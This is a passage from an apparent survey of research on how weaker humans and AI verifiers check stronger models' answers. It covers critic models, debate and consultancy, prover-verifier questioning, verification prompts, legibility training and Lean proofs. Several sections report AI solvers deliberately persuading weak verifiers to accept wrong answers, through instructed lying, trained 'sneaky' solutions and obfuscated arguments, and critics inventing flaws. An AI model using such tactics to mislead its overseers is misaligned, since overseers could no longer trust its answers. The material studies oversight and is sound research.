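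Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. On findings where experts usually agree, diagnosing first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small, and with so few radiologists they could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone reached 94%.

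Once the radiologists had recorded a diagnosis, they almost never changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which amounts to about 5% of the judgements where they had disagreed with the AI. Diagnosing first protected them from the AI's influence partly by making them ignore its advice. They rated the advice as useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. The procedure did not take noticeably longer, perhaps because they spent so little time on the advice afterwards.

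The same trade-off appears in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged whether two photos showed the same person, with advice from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people decided first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. They followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, including when it was correct, and they were no more accurate overall. With an adviser this reliable, most disagreements are probably the person's mistake, so a procedure that makes people stick to their own answers leaves more of those mistakes uncorrected.

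A trial with doctors found a possible advantage to seeing the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnoses. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, seeing it first raised scores by about nine points. The AI averaged 87% on its own, so its influence usually helped.

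Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians' answers influenced the AI. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering them. Yet its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Zhou's judge ignored a visible answer to a school mathematics problem, but it could solve that problem easily. Diagnosis leaves far more room for judgement, so it is safer to let the AI finish its own analysis before showing it anyone else's.

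## Critics, opposing arguments and questioning the solver

A verifier that cannot solve a problem has no answer of its own to compare with the candidate solution, but it may still recognise an error that someone else points out. In the squaring example, a reader who would never have thought of testing −2 can confirm in seconds that it fails once a critic suggests it. Researchers have therefore tried adding a critic that lists flaws, adding an opponent that argues for another answer, and letting the verifier question the solver.

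All of these procedures give the verifier more arguments to read, and those arguments can be wrong too. A verifier that cannot check an objection may believe whoever sounds more convincing. An alternative that requires no checking is to accept everything the solver produces, which gives the correct verdict 90% of the time if the solver is right 90% of the time.

### Critics that list flaws

CriticGPT was an early critic model, based on GPT-4, that commented on code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it mostly on programs with known bugs. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program, described it, then rated several critiques of the program. A rater who didn't know about a bug might not notice that a critique had missed it.

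One program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether each file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reader can confirm this without trusting CriticGPT, because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir".

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The higher catch rate and the extra complaints are connected, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list wrote more comprehensive critiques than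 contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted wrong objections. The study did not measure how often people with the critic's help accepted wrong programs or rejected correct ones, so it doesn't show whether they did better than a policy of trusting ChatGPT.

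Later work has found other weaknesses in critics. In *RefCritic* (2025), fine-tuning made critics better at judging solutions to competition mathematics problems, but their comments barely helped the solver correct its work. The comments were often vague or restated the problem. Such a critic may be right that a solution is wrong without giving the verifier anything to check. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of research papers, in rare cases, criticised figures they had never seen. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, questioned a caption's mention of a "z-axis" when it had received only the paper's text. A reader who doesn't understand the figure is unlikely to notice that such a criticism is invented.

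A critique may also anchor the judgments of verifiers who read it. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and different raters, the closer agreement could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat verifiers who read the same critique as independent.

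### Whether the critic found the real flaw

A test that records only verdicts counts it as a success when a critic rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that can help catch such cases. They contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, and experts have recorded what is wrong with most of the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore test separately whether a critic notices that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the flaw.

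A model can recognize that a solution is flawed without being able to name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When o3 also received a correct solution to compare with, it named the same first error as the experts in 79%. Critics can therefore find some of the errors they miss when they have a good reference solution.

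One set of programming examples is closer to what a verifier faces when it reads a critique. Each example is an argument that reaches the right verdict on a program but gives faulty reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another on these examples, so part of the difficulty may lie in deciding what counts as the flaw. As with the believable syllogisms, a true conclusion seems to make bad reasoning harder to see. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer critics may do better.

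### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, the verifier. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. Each debater gains by exposing what the other has left out, so the judge should no longer depend on one solution's framing. In the squaring example, a debater arguing against the faulty solution has an incentive to suggest substituting −2.

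Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. A judge who always believes the consultant is then right 50% of the time, however capable the consultant is. Debate can beat this version of consultancy without being better than trusting a model that gives its honest answer.

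Early tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the QuALITY reading questions and hid the story from the judge, but let the debaters quote from it. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy or answering without the story. But the judge in this setup learns something about the story from every quotation, whereas someone checking a mathematical solution usually has the whole text already.

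*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the same model or weaker ones judged them.

| Comparison | Result for judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate against consultancy with assigned answers | Debate was better on all the tasks |
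| Debate against answering alone, with a text hidden from the judge | Debate was better |
| Debate against reading the hidden text directly | Debate was not better |
| Debate against answering alone, with nothing hidden | Mixed, with little or no advantage for debate |

In another version, called open consultancy, the consultant argued for the answer it thought was right. Judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. A judge like this does worse than one who accepts every answer. For example, if the consultant is right 80% of the time and the judge agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, the judge is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A judge who accepted every answer would be right in 80%.

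In the corresponding version of debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much better when it was wrong. The opposition therefore helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. But it can still lower overall accuracy if the first debater is almost always right, because the small loss on its many correct answers can outweigh the gain on its few errors.

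### Critics that may agree

A debater told to oppose a correct answer has to argue for something false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this by letting the critic agree or disagree with the solver. The solver answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The critic, a second copy of the same model, then argued for or against that answer. The judge, a weaker model, could see the problem, the answer and both arguments. In the comparison condition, only the solver argued.

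Adding the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for three of the five model pairs, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. In one of these pairs, the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, compared with 62.5% for the solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a judge would gain almost nothing from an answer-first check, but it could still use a specific objection, such as that a proposed rule did not fit one of the example grids.

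With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that, unlike in the successful pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking. When only the solver argued, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in 82% of the sampled correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed. Five pairs are too few to show which difference matters more, or whether both simply reflect weaker models.

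A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts. The judges that benefited ended up about as accurate as the critic. Accepting every answer would have been right 60–74% of the time across the five pairs, while the same models acting as critics were right about 76–91% of the time. So the successful judges probably did better than accepting every answer, but adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well.

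Judges that still made errors on the logic puzzles had mostly adopted the solver's framing, while those that still made errors on the programming problems had mostly taken shortcuts.

### People judging debates

The newest experiment with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three short turns each, and the consultant.

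Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve, and its final score was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who were very confident after the exchange were right more often.

Participants could have done much better by asking an AI system directly. Five commercial models answered the same kind of questions without debate and were right 84% to 93% of the time. The comparison is harsh because the researchers deliberately included many misinformed people, but it shows that debate can correct people's beliefs and still leave them much less accurate than if they had trusted a capable model.

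Debate was less reliable for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. In both cases, it moved slightly further towards that belief after reading a debate. When a judge sees arguments on both sides, it can pick the ones that suit its existing view.

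These experiments all used models with no training in debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### When the opponent cannot expose the flaw

Debate reduces the influence of a solution's framing only if the opponent looks at the problem differently. Suppose both debaters divide x² = 2x by x and then argue about whether the result is 2 or −2. The judge will correctly choose 2, and nobody will mention that x = 0 is missing. Shared errors like this are more likely in the experiments above because they used the same model on both sides. Offering the judge two fixed answers also assumes that one of them is right. Some of the First Proof attempts answered an easier question than the one asked, and a debate about such a proof could miss the substitution.

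The opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where. Simpson was in this position with Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem, and a weak judge would have had little chance of telling which side was right. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater can spread an error across a long argument in which each step looks plausible, and finding the bad step may take more work than either the honest debater or the judge can do.

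In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate intended to reduce this problem. Elasky and colleagues did not test that form, and their tasks were unusually favourable to critics, because a critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails. The judge doesn't need to know which line is at fault.

### Questioning the solver

In debate and consultancy, the persuaders supply most of the arguments. *Prover–Verifier Deliberation* gives the verifier more control by letting it choose what the solver must justify. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions in *Trust but Verify*.

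1. The solver, which they call the prover, gives an answer, three to five separate claims that support it, and a short explanation of how they fit together.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful.
3. After a challenge, the solver defends that claim in more detail or changes its answer.
4. The exchange continues until the verifier decides. In most runs the limit was 12 rounds, after which the answer counted as rejected.

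The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the solver has never changed it. Other answers could go to a stronger model or a person.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports how often correct and incorrect first answers passed this test. The table covers the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test across many academic subjects.

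| Test, solver and verifier | First answers that were correct (%) | Correct acceptance rate (%) | False acceptance rate (%) | Accepted answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 67 | 15 | 94 |
| GPQA: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77 | 54 | 4 | 98 |
| GPQA: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96 | 57 | 38 | 97 |
| HLE: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 25 | 32 | 15 |
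| HLE: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 73 | 37 | 59 |

Whether this beats trusting the solver depends on how the verdicts are used. Sonnet's answers on GPQA were correct 76% of the time, and the ones Haiku accepted after questioning were correct 94% of the time. But Haiku also rejected a third of the correct answers. If a good verdict means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one, Haiku gave good verdicts on 71% of the questions, which is worse than the 76% it would have reached by accepting everything. Flash-Lite added almost nothing, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was already right 96% of the time and Flash-Lite rejected many of its correct answers.

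On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. A weak verifier most needs help with claims it cannot evaluate, and here questioning the solver did not help. The stronger pairing did distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on the same questions, but its verifier was not weak.

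Asking the solver the same question several times is another alternative that takes little compute. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times on 72% of the GPQA questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. When Haiku was required to issue at least one challenge, the system accepted only 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were correct. Repetition therefore yielded more accepted answers, and a larger share of them were correct, but it used eight model calls per question compared with about six. (The May paper's figures for Sonnet and Haiku without the required challenge, 84.2% correct among the 77% accepted, also differ from those in the table.)

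Questioning the solver caught some errors that repetition missed. In repeated runs, Sonnet unanimously approved 12 wrong answers, and the version with a compulsory challenge rejected eight of them. It also rejected 27 correct answers that Sonnet had unanimously approved. When both methods approved an answer, it was right 96% of the time, so the verifier's challenges seem to have added some information that repetition did not.

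### What a guarantee would require

In their September paper, Zhang and colleagues ask when questioning can offer a guarantee against any solver, however persuasive. They adapt the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a limited verifier tests a powerful prover's claims by asking questions that a false claim is likely to fail.

Their main example is an AI model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. In each round, the organiser picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If at least one of 100 requirements is unmet, each check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking an unmet one, regardless of the model's answers.

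Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the verifier does carry it out correctly. Then

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

and the limit for several checks is the product of the limits for each. In the schedule example q is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, the limit for one check is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Each check also gives a correct schedule another chance to fail through the organiser's mistake, so a long review may reject almost everything.

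The method suits other tasks better, such as checking whether two matrices (tables of numbers) have been multiplied correctly. A wrong product passes a quick random test at most half the time. With five such tests, it is accepted at most about 3% of the time, if the verifier carries out nearly all of them correctly.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the verifier has checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and carries them out with known reliability even when the solver presents the evidence confusingly. It also assumes that the verifier chooses at least some checks in a way the solver cannot influence. In the schedule example, the list of requirements comes from the task rather than the solver's argument, so the solver does not control the framing. A verifier reading a proof with a missing case usually has no such list, and could not write one without already knowing about the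 case.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. The guarantee also does not apply to the results in the table above, because those AI verifiers chose their own challenges and decided when they were satisfied.

### A solver told to defend a wrong answer

The earlier experiments with Prover–Verifier Deliberation relied on the assumption that the solver argues for its best answer. To test what happens when it doesn't, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about this instruction, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), an increase that could easily be due to chance.

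Both rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, though that figure comes from only 47 mistakes. One likely reason is that Sonnet lied about every question, including easy ones on which Haiku could recognise a wrong answer, whereas its honest mistakes came from questions it found hard. Sonnet was also following an instruction to deceive and had never practised on Haiku. In Zhou's experiments, solvers trained on a judge's approval produced errors that even judges they had not trained with accepted more often, so the low rates here are weak evidence of how often Haiku would accept lies from a trained solver.

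## Reading instructions, clearer solutions and machine-checked proofs

A critic, an opponent or a chance to ask questions gives the verifier more arguments to weigh. Other procedures instead change how the verifier reads the solution or the form in which the solver must write it. The strictest form is a proof in a formal language, which a computer program can check.

### Repeating an error or repairing it

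Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied how AI verifiers come to accept flawed proofs. Two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open-weight models judged AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

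The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate (the paper's "false negative rate") was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while the correct acceptance rates differed by only about one point.

When Naik and colleagues read the explanations for these mistakes, they found two common patterns. In the first, the verifier repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. In the second, the verifier silently repairs the proof and approves it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with another proof, inventing the justification missing from an incomplete case analysis.

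When a verifier repeats an error, it has adopted the solution's framing. It can also repair the error by supplying its own justification, which means it has detected, at some level, that the argument is incomplete. Experienced readers routinely fill small gaps, and mathematics would be unreadable if they didn't. Filling a gap is a mistake when the gap is the whole difficulty of the problem or when the invented justification is false.

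### Instructions that target these habits

One strict prompt, which required step-by-step evaluation, brought the false acceptance rate close to zero for most of the models, but it also made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading one step at a time may miss the overall structure that explains an apparent gap.

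They then looked for instructions that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the actual error. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct proof and a marking scheme. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote and revised prompts until nearly every error had at least one prompt that exposed it. A verdict of "incorrect" counted only if the verifier's objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

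The search produced 12 prompts, which together exposed all but 3 of the 140 errors. They give the verifier quite different jobs:

- One asks it to find every stated lemma and try to disprove it with a simple example.
- Another asks whether each conclusion follows from its premises, with a warning about reversed implications.
- The "Extreme Skeptic" prompt starts from the assumption that the proof is wrong. It was the strictest of the 12, but on its own it exposed only 108 of the errors.

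The "Proof Repair" prompt makes use of the second bad habit. It tells the verifier to act as an editor and ask of each step, "If this step were wrong, what would need to change to fix it?" The verifier must reject the proof if it needs a specific change, such as an extra case or assumption. A model that tends to fill gaps can still do so, but now has to report each one. In the squaring example, the repair would be to add a line that tests 1 and −2 in the original equation, which would show that −2 fails.

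The 137 out of 140 result overstates how well the prompts would do on new proofs, because Claude Code used these same errors to revise the prompts. It was told to keep them general, but the lemma prompt includes a specific warning about splitting a tree (a kind of network) by removing an edge. The researchers also checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's descriptions by hand. With the same prompts, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 of the errors and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90. About 85% of their objections matched the descriptions.

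Rejecting a proof whenever it fails under any of the 12 prompts would also be far too strict. Some of the prompts, used alone, made the verifier reject more than a third of correct proofs. If each prompt made it reject just 10% of correct proofs, independently of the other prompts, 72% of correct proofs would fail under at least one.

### Combining several readings

Naik and colleagues therefore searched again for actual verification, this time for prompts and a voting rule that would maximise balanced accuracy. The resulting system calls the model 12 times, five times with the same general grading prompt and seven times with specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

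On a set of proofs called ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model also became more consistent, giving the same verdict in all three runs for 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%.

Naik and colleagues also report separate error rates for IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). On this set, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls accepted 86% of the correct proofs and 14% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of the flawed ones with a single prompt. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had the full 7 points, so some of the flawed proofs had only small errors. About a quarter of the set falls into a category that Luong and colleagues describe as almost correct, with minor errors. The 140 flawed proofs used in the first search also came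 from this set.

Rejecting a proof takes five objections, so an error that only one specialised prompt can expose will get through, which the average doesn't show. The first set of prompts caught nearly every error because a single objection was enough to reject a proof. No voting rule can reject proofs on a single valid objection and also disregard mistaken objections to correct proofs, unless there is some other way to tell good objections from bad ones.

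Separate readings with different instructions seem to matter. When the researchers merged all the instructions into one long prompt, the models did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than using varied prompts. That agrees with the earlier finding that a vote over 16 quick verdicts from the same small model hardly helped.

One of the specialised prompts addresses framing by requiring the verifier to state what the problem asks for, then what the proof establishes, and then look for differences. This comparison could expose the one-way argument in the squaring example, and it might have caught the attempts at First Proof's Problem 2 that answered an easier question.

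Instructions can also help human readers. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* reports that readers trained to explain a proof to themselves understood it better. But understanding a correct proof is a different skill from noticing that a proof is wrong, and a reader who is good at explaining steps might also be good at rationalizing bad ones.

### Structured proofs

Someone who can decide how a solution is written can rely less on how it is read. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has argued since the 1990s that mathematicians should stop writing proofs as continuous prose. In *Making Math More Rigorous* (2022), he cites evidence that about a third of published mathematics papers contain significant errors.

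Lamport's alternative is a hierarchy of numbered statements, which he explains in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011). Each statement has its own proof, which cites the earlier statements and theorems it relies on. If a proof is too brief to be convincing, the writer expands it into another numbered list one level down. In the last step, marked Q.E.D., the writer must explain why the steps above it establish the claim.

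The faulty solution to √(x + 3) = x + 1 would look like this:

**Claim.** √(x + 3) = x + 1 exactly when x = 1 or x = −2.

1. If √(x + 3) = x + 1, then x = 1 or x = −2. *Proof:* Square both sides and factorise.
2. If x = 1 or x = −2, then √(x + 3) = x + 1. *Proof:* ?
3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* By steps 1 and 2.

The original version omitted the second statement, and nothing drew attention to the gap. In this version, the last step requires it. A careless solver could still replace the question mark with "reverse the algebra", but the mistake would then be a single false line that a verifier could test by substituting −2.

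Lamport's own example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* that a function whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. The proof begins, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b." A structured proof would require a justification for that step, and none exists, because Spivak's definition of an interval allows a single point. The sentence was meant to say that it is enough to consider any two such points, since that is what "increasing" means, but the proof never explains this. It also applies a theorem that requires the function to be continuous, without mentioning that continuity follows from a result 36 pages earlier.

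Experienced readers fill the gaps in Spivak's sound argument without noticing, and they may do the same with an unsound one. Lamport reports that a well-known topology textbook contains a faulty proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, and that he could rediscover the fault only by writing the proof in structured form. Another mathematician missed the error when he tried the same exercise by hand, but found it hours later while typing up his version to send to Lamport.

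This suggests that much of the benefit goes to whoever structures the proof, so a verifier may learn more by rewriting a solution in this form than by receiving one already structured. Lamport claims only that structure makes avoiding errors "possible, not inevitable", and his evidence is two decades of personal experience. One journal referee found the style of his longest proofs very tedious, while another thought it might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

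Experiments with students give mixed results. Undergraduates who read structured proofs designed for teaching were better at recognising a good summary than those who read ordinary proofs, but somewhat worse at answering questions about the justifications within the proof. Many also complained that the structured text jumped around. In geometry, secondary school students became significantly better at finding and correcting mistakes when a computer display organised the steps of a proof around parts of the diagram.

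The format also lets the solver write the claim at the top. If the solver had claimed only that any solution must be 1 or −2, step 1 would have completed a valid proof of the wrong claim.

### Training solvers to write clearly

AI developers can train a solver to write solutions that a weaker model can easily check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Such training might be necessary because a model they trained only to reach correct answers began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

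The alternative was a game with repeated rounds.

1. A small model, the verifier, trains on correct and incorrect solutions and learns to predict which are correct.
2. A much larger model, the solver, trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
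3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the solver's. A verifier as large as the solver did not become harder to fool, and one a tenth of the usual size made the training unstable.

People's accuracy on the helpful solutions improved over the rounds. The main test used 75 people and 15,983 judgements, with an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions. By the end, people judged the solutions as well as they judged the original model's, and the solver's accuracy had risen about half as much as it did under training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a *legibility tax*.

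### Whether clarity exposes errors or hides them

The sneaky solutions show how a clear style can make an error harder to see. In one question, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies by five both times and gets 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question.

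People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this finding comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

These results are compatible with the improvement on helpful solutions, because training rewarded one role for being right and the other for being wrong. Clear writing helped people with the helpful solutions but probably misled them with the others. RLHF on approval alone rewards looking right whether or not the answer is right, which may be why it made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correctness because they knew the answers to the training problems. For problems that nobody has solved, they would have to hope that what the model learned carries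 over.

A verifier also cannot treat clear style as a sign of correctness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found that models that fail to solve a problem often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs, so they compared the style of two proofs only when both were correct. Instructions could make the proofs more concise or easier to follow, but often moderately reduced correctness.

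*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the ordinary game.

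These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. A faithful translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers. Kim and Lee note that in their idealised game, a translator given a wrong answer has the same task as the sneaky one, though the reward they used in practice was more complicated. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the verifier has learned to reject polished errors.

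A broader comparison suggests that clear reasoning does more to protect correct solutions than to expose wrong ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) scored the legibility of 12 models' reasoning by giving weaker models the opening part of it and measuring how often they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate solver but came second to last for legibility. More accurate models tended to be less legible, but the most legible model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was also among the most accurate.

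They then had the small model Phi-3-Mini judge whether the reasoning was correct, sometimes after planting an error in it.

- **Mathematics:** When the reasoning came from more legible models, Phi-3-Mini caught more of the errors, and more of its rejections were justified.
- **Logic puzzles:** More of its rejections were justified, but it did not catch more of the planted errors.
- **Graduate-level science:** Legibility made no clear difference once the researchers took the length of the reasoning into account.

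The science result is what one would expect if the verifier lacks the facts. All these results are correlations across a dozen models, so something other than legibility may explain them.

### What Lean checks

A human or AI reader may give too much credit to even the clearest solution. Lamport's *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)* places structured proofs between ordinary proofs, which are easy to write and often wrong, and machine-checked proofs, which are almost never wrong but very hard to write. AI has since made machine-checked proofs easier to write. Petrov and colleagues list several systems that use language models to write proofs for Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematics.

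A Lean proof begins with a theorem written in Lean's formal language. The author may use automated tools or an AI model to build the proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof using a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel accepts the proof only if each part follows from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved, and the whole proves the stated theorem.

Persuasive writing has no effect because it never reaches the kernel. A step still needs a proof even if the author adds a comment calling it obvious. The author's fame makes no difference either, and the kernel cannot silently repair a gap. For example, a formal version of Kempe's argument would have to prove that his second colour swap still works after the first, which is impossible because the claim is false.

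A user still needs to confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder, called "sorry", where a proof is missing, and add axioms of their own. It warns about placeholders and can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, makes this point about Safe, a system that uses Lean to check the individual steps of AI reasoning. An AI model writes the formal statements, including the cases they cover, so an omitted case can go unnoticed even if every proof is valid. Yin's paper mainly classifies verification methods. Yin assessed 11 of its 17 examples from their abstracts, but assessed Safe from the full text.

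The squaring example shows how small the difference can be. A formal statement could claim that √(x + 3) = x + 1 *if and only if* x is 1 or −2. That is false, so it has no valid proof. Replacing "if and only if" with a one-way "implies" makes the statement true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A reader who saw only that the proof had passed might believe that both numbers were solutions.

Lamport's discussion of Spivak contains a real case of a theorem with a missing condition. Spivak's version of the Mean Value Theorem says roughly that if a function f is smooth enough between a and b, then at some x in between, its slope equals the average slope:

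f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

The theorem does not state that a is less than b. If they are equal, there is no number between them, and the formula divides by zero. This is unlikely to mislead human readers, since Spivak explains elsewhere that such notation almost always assumes a < b.

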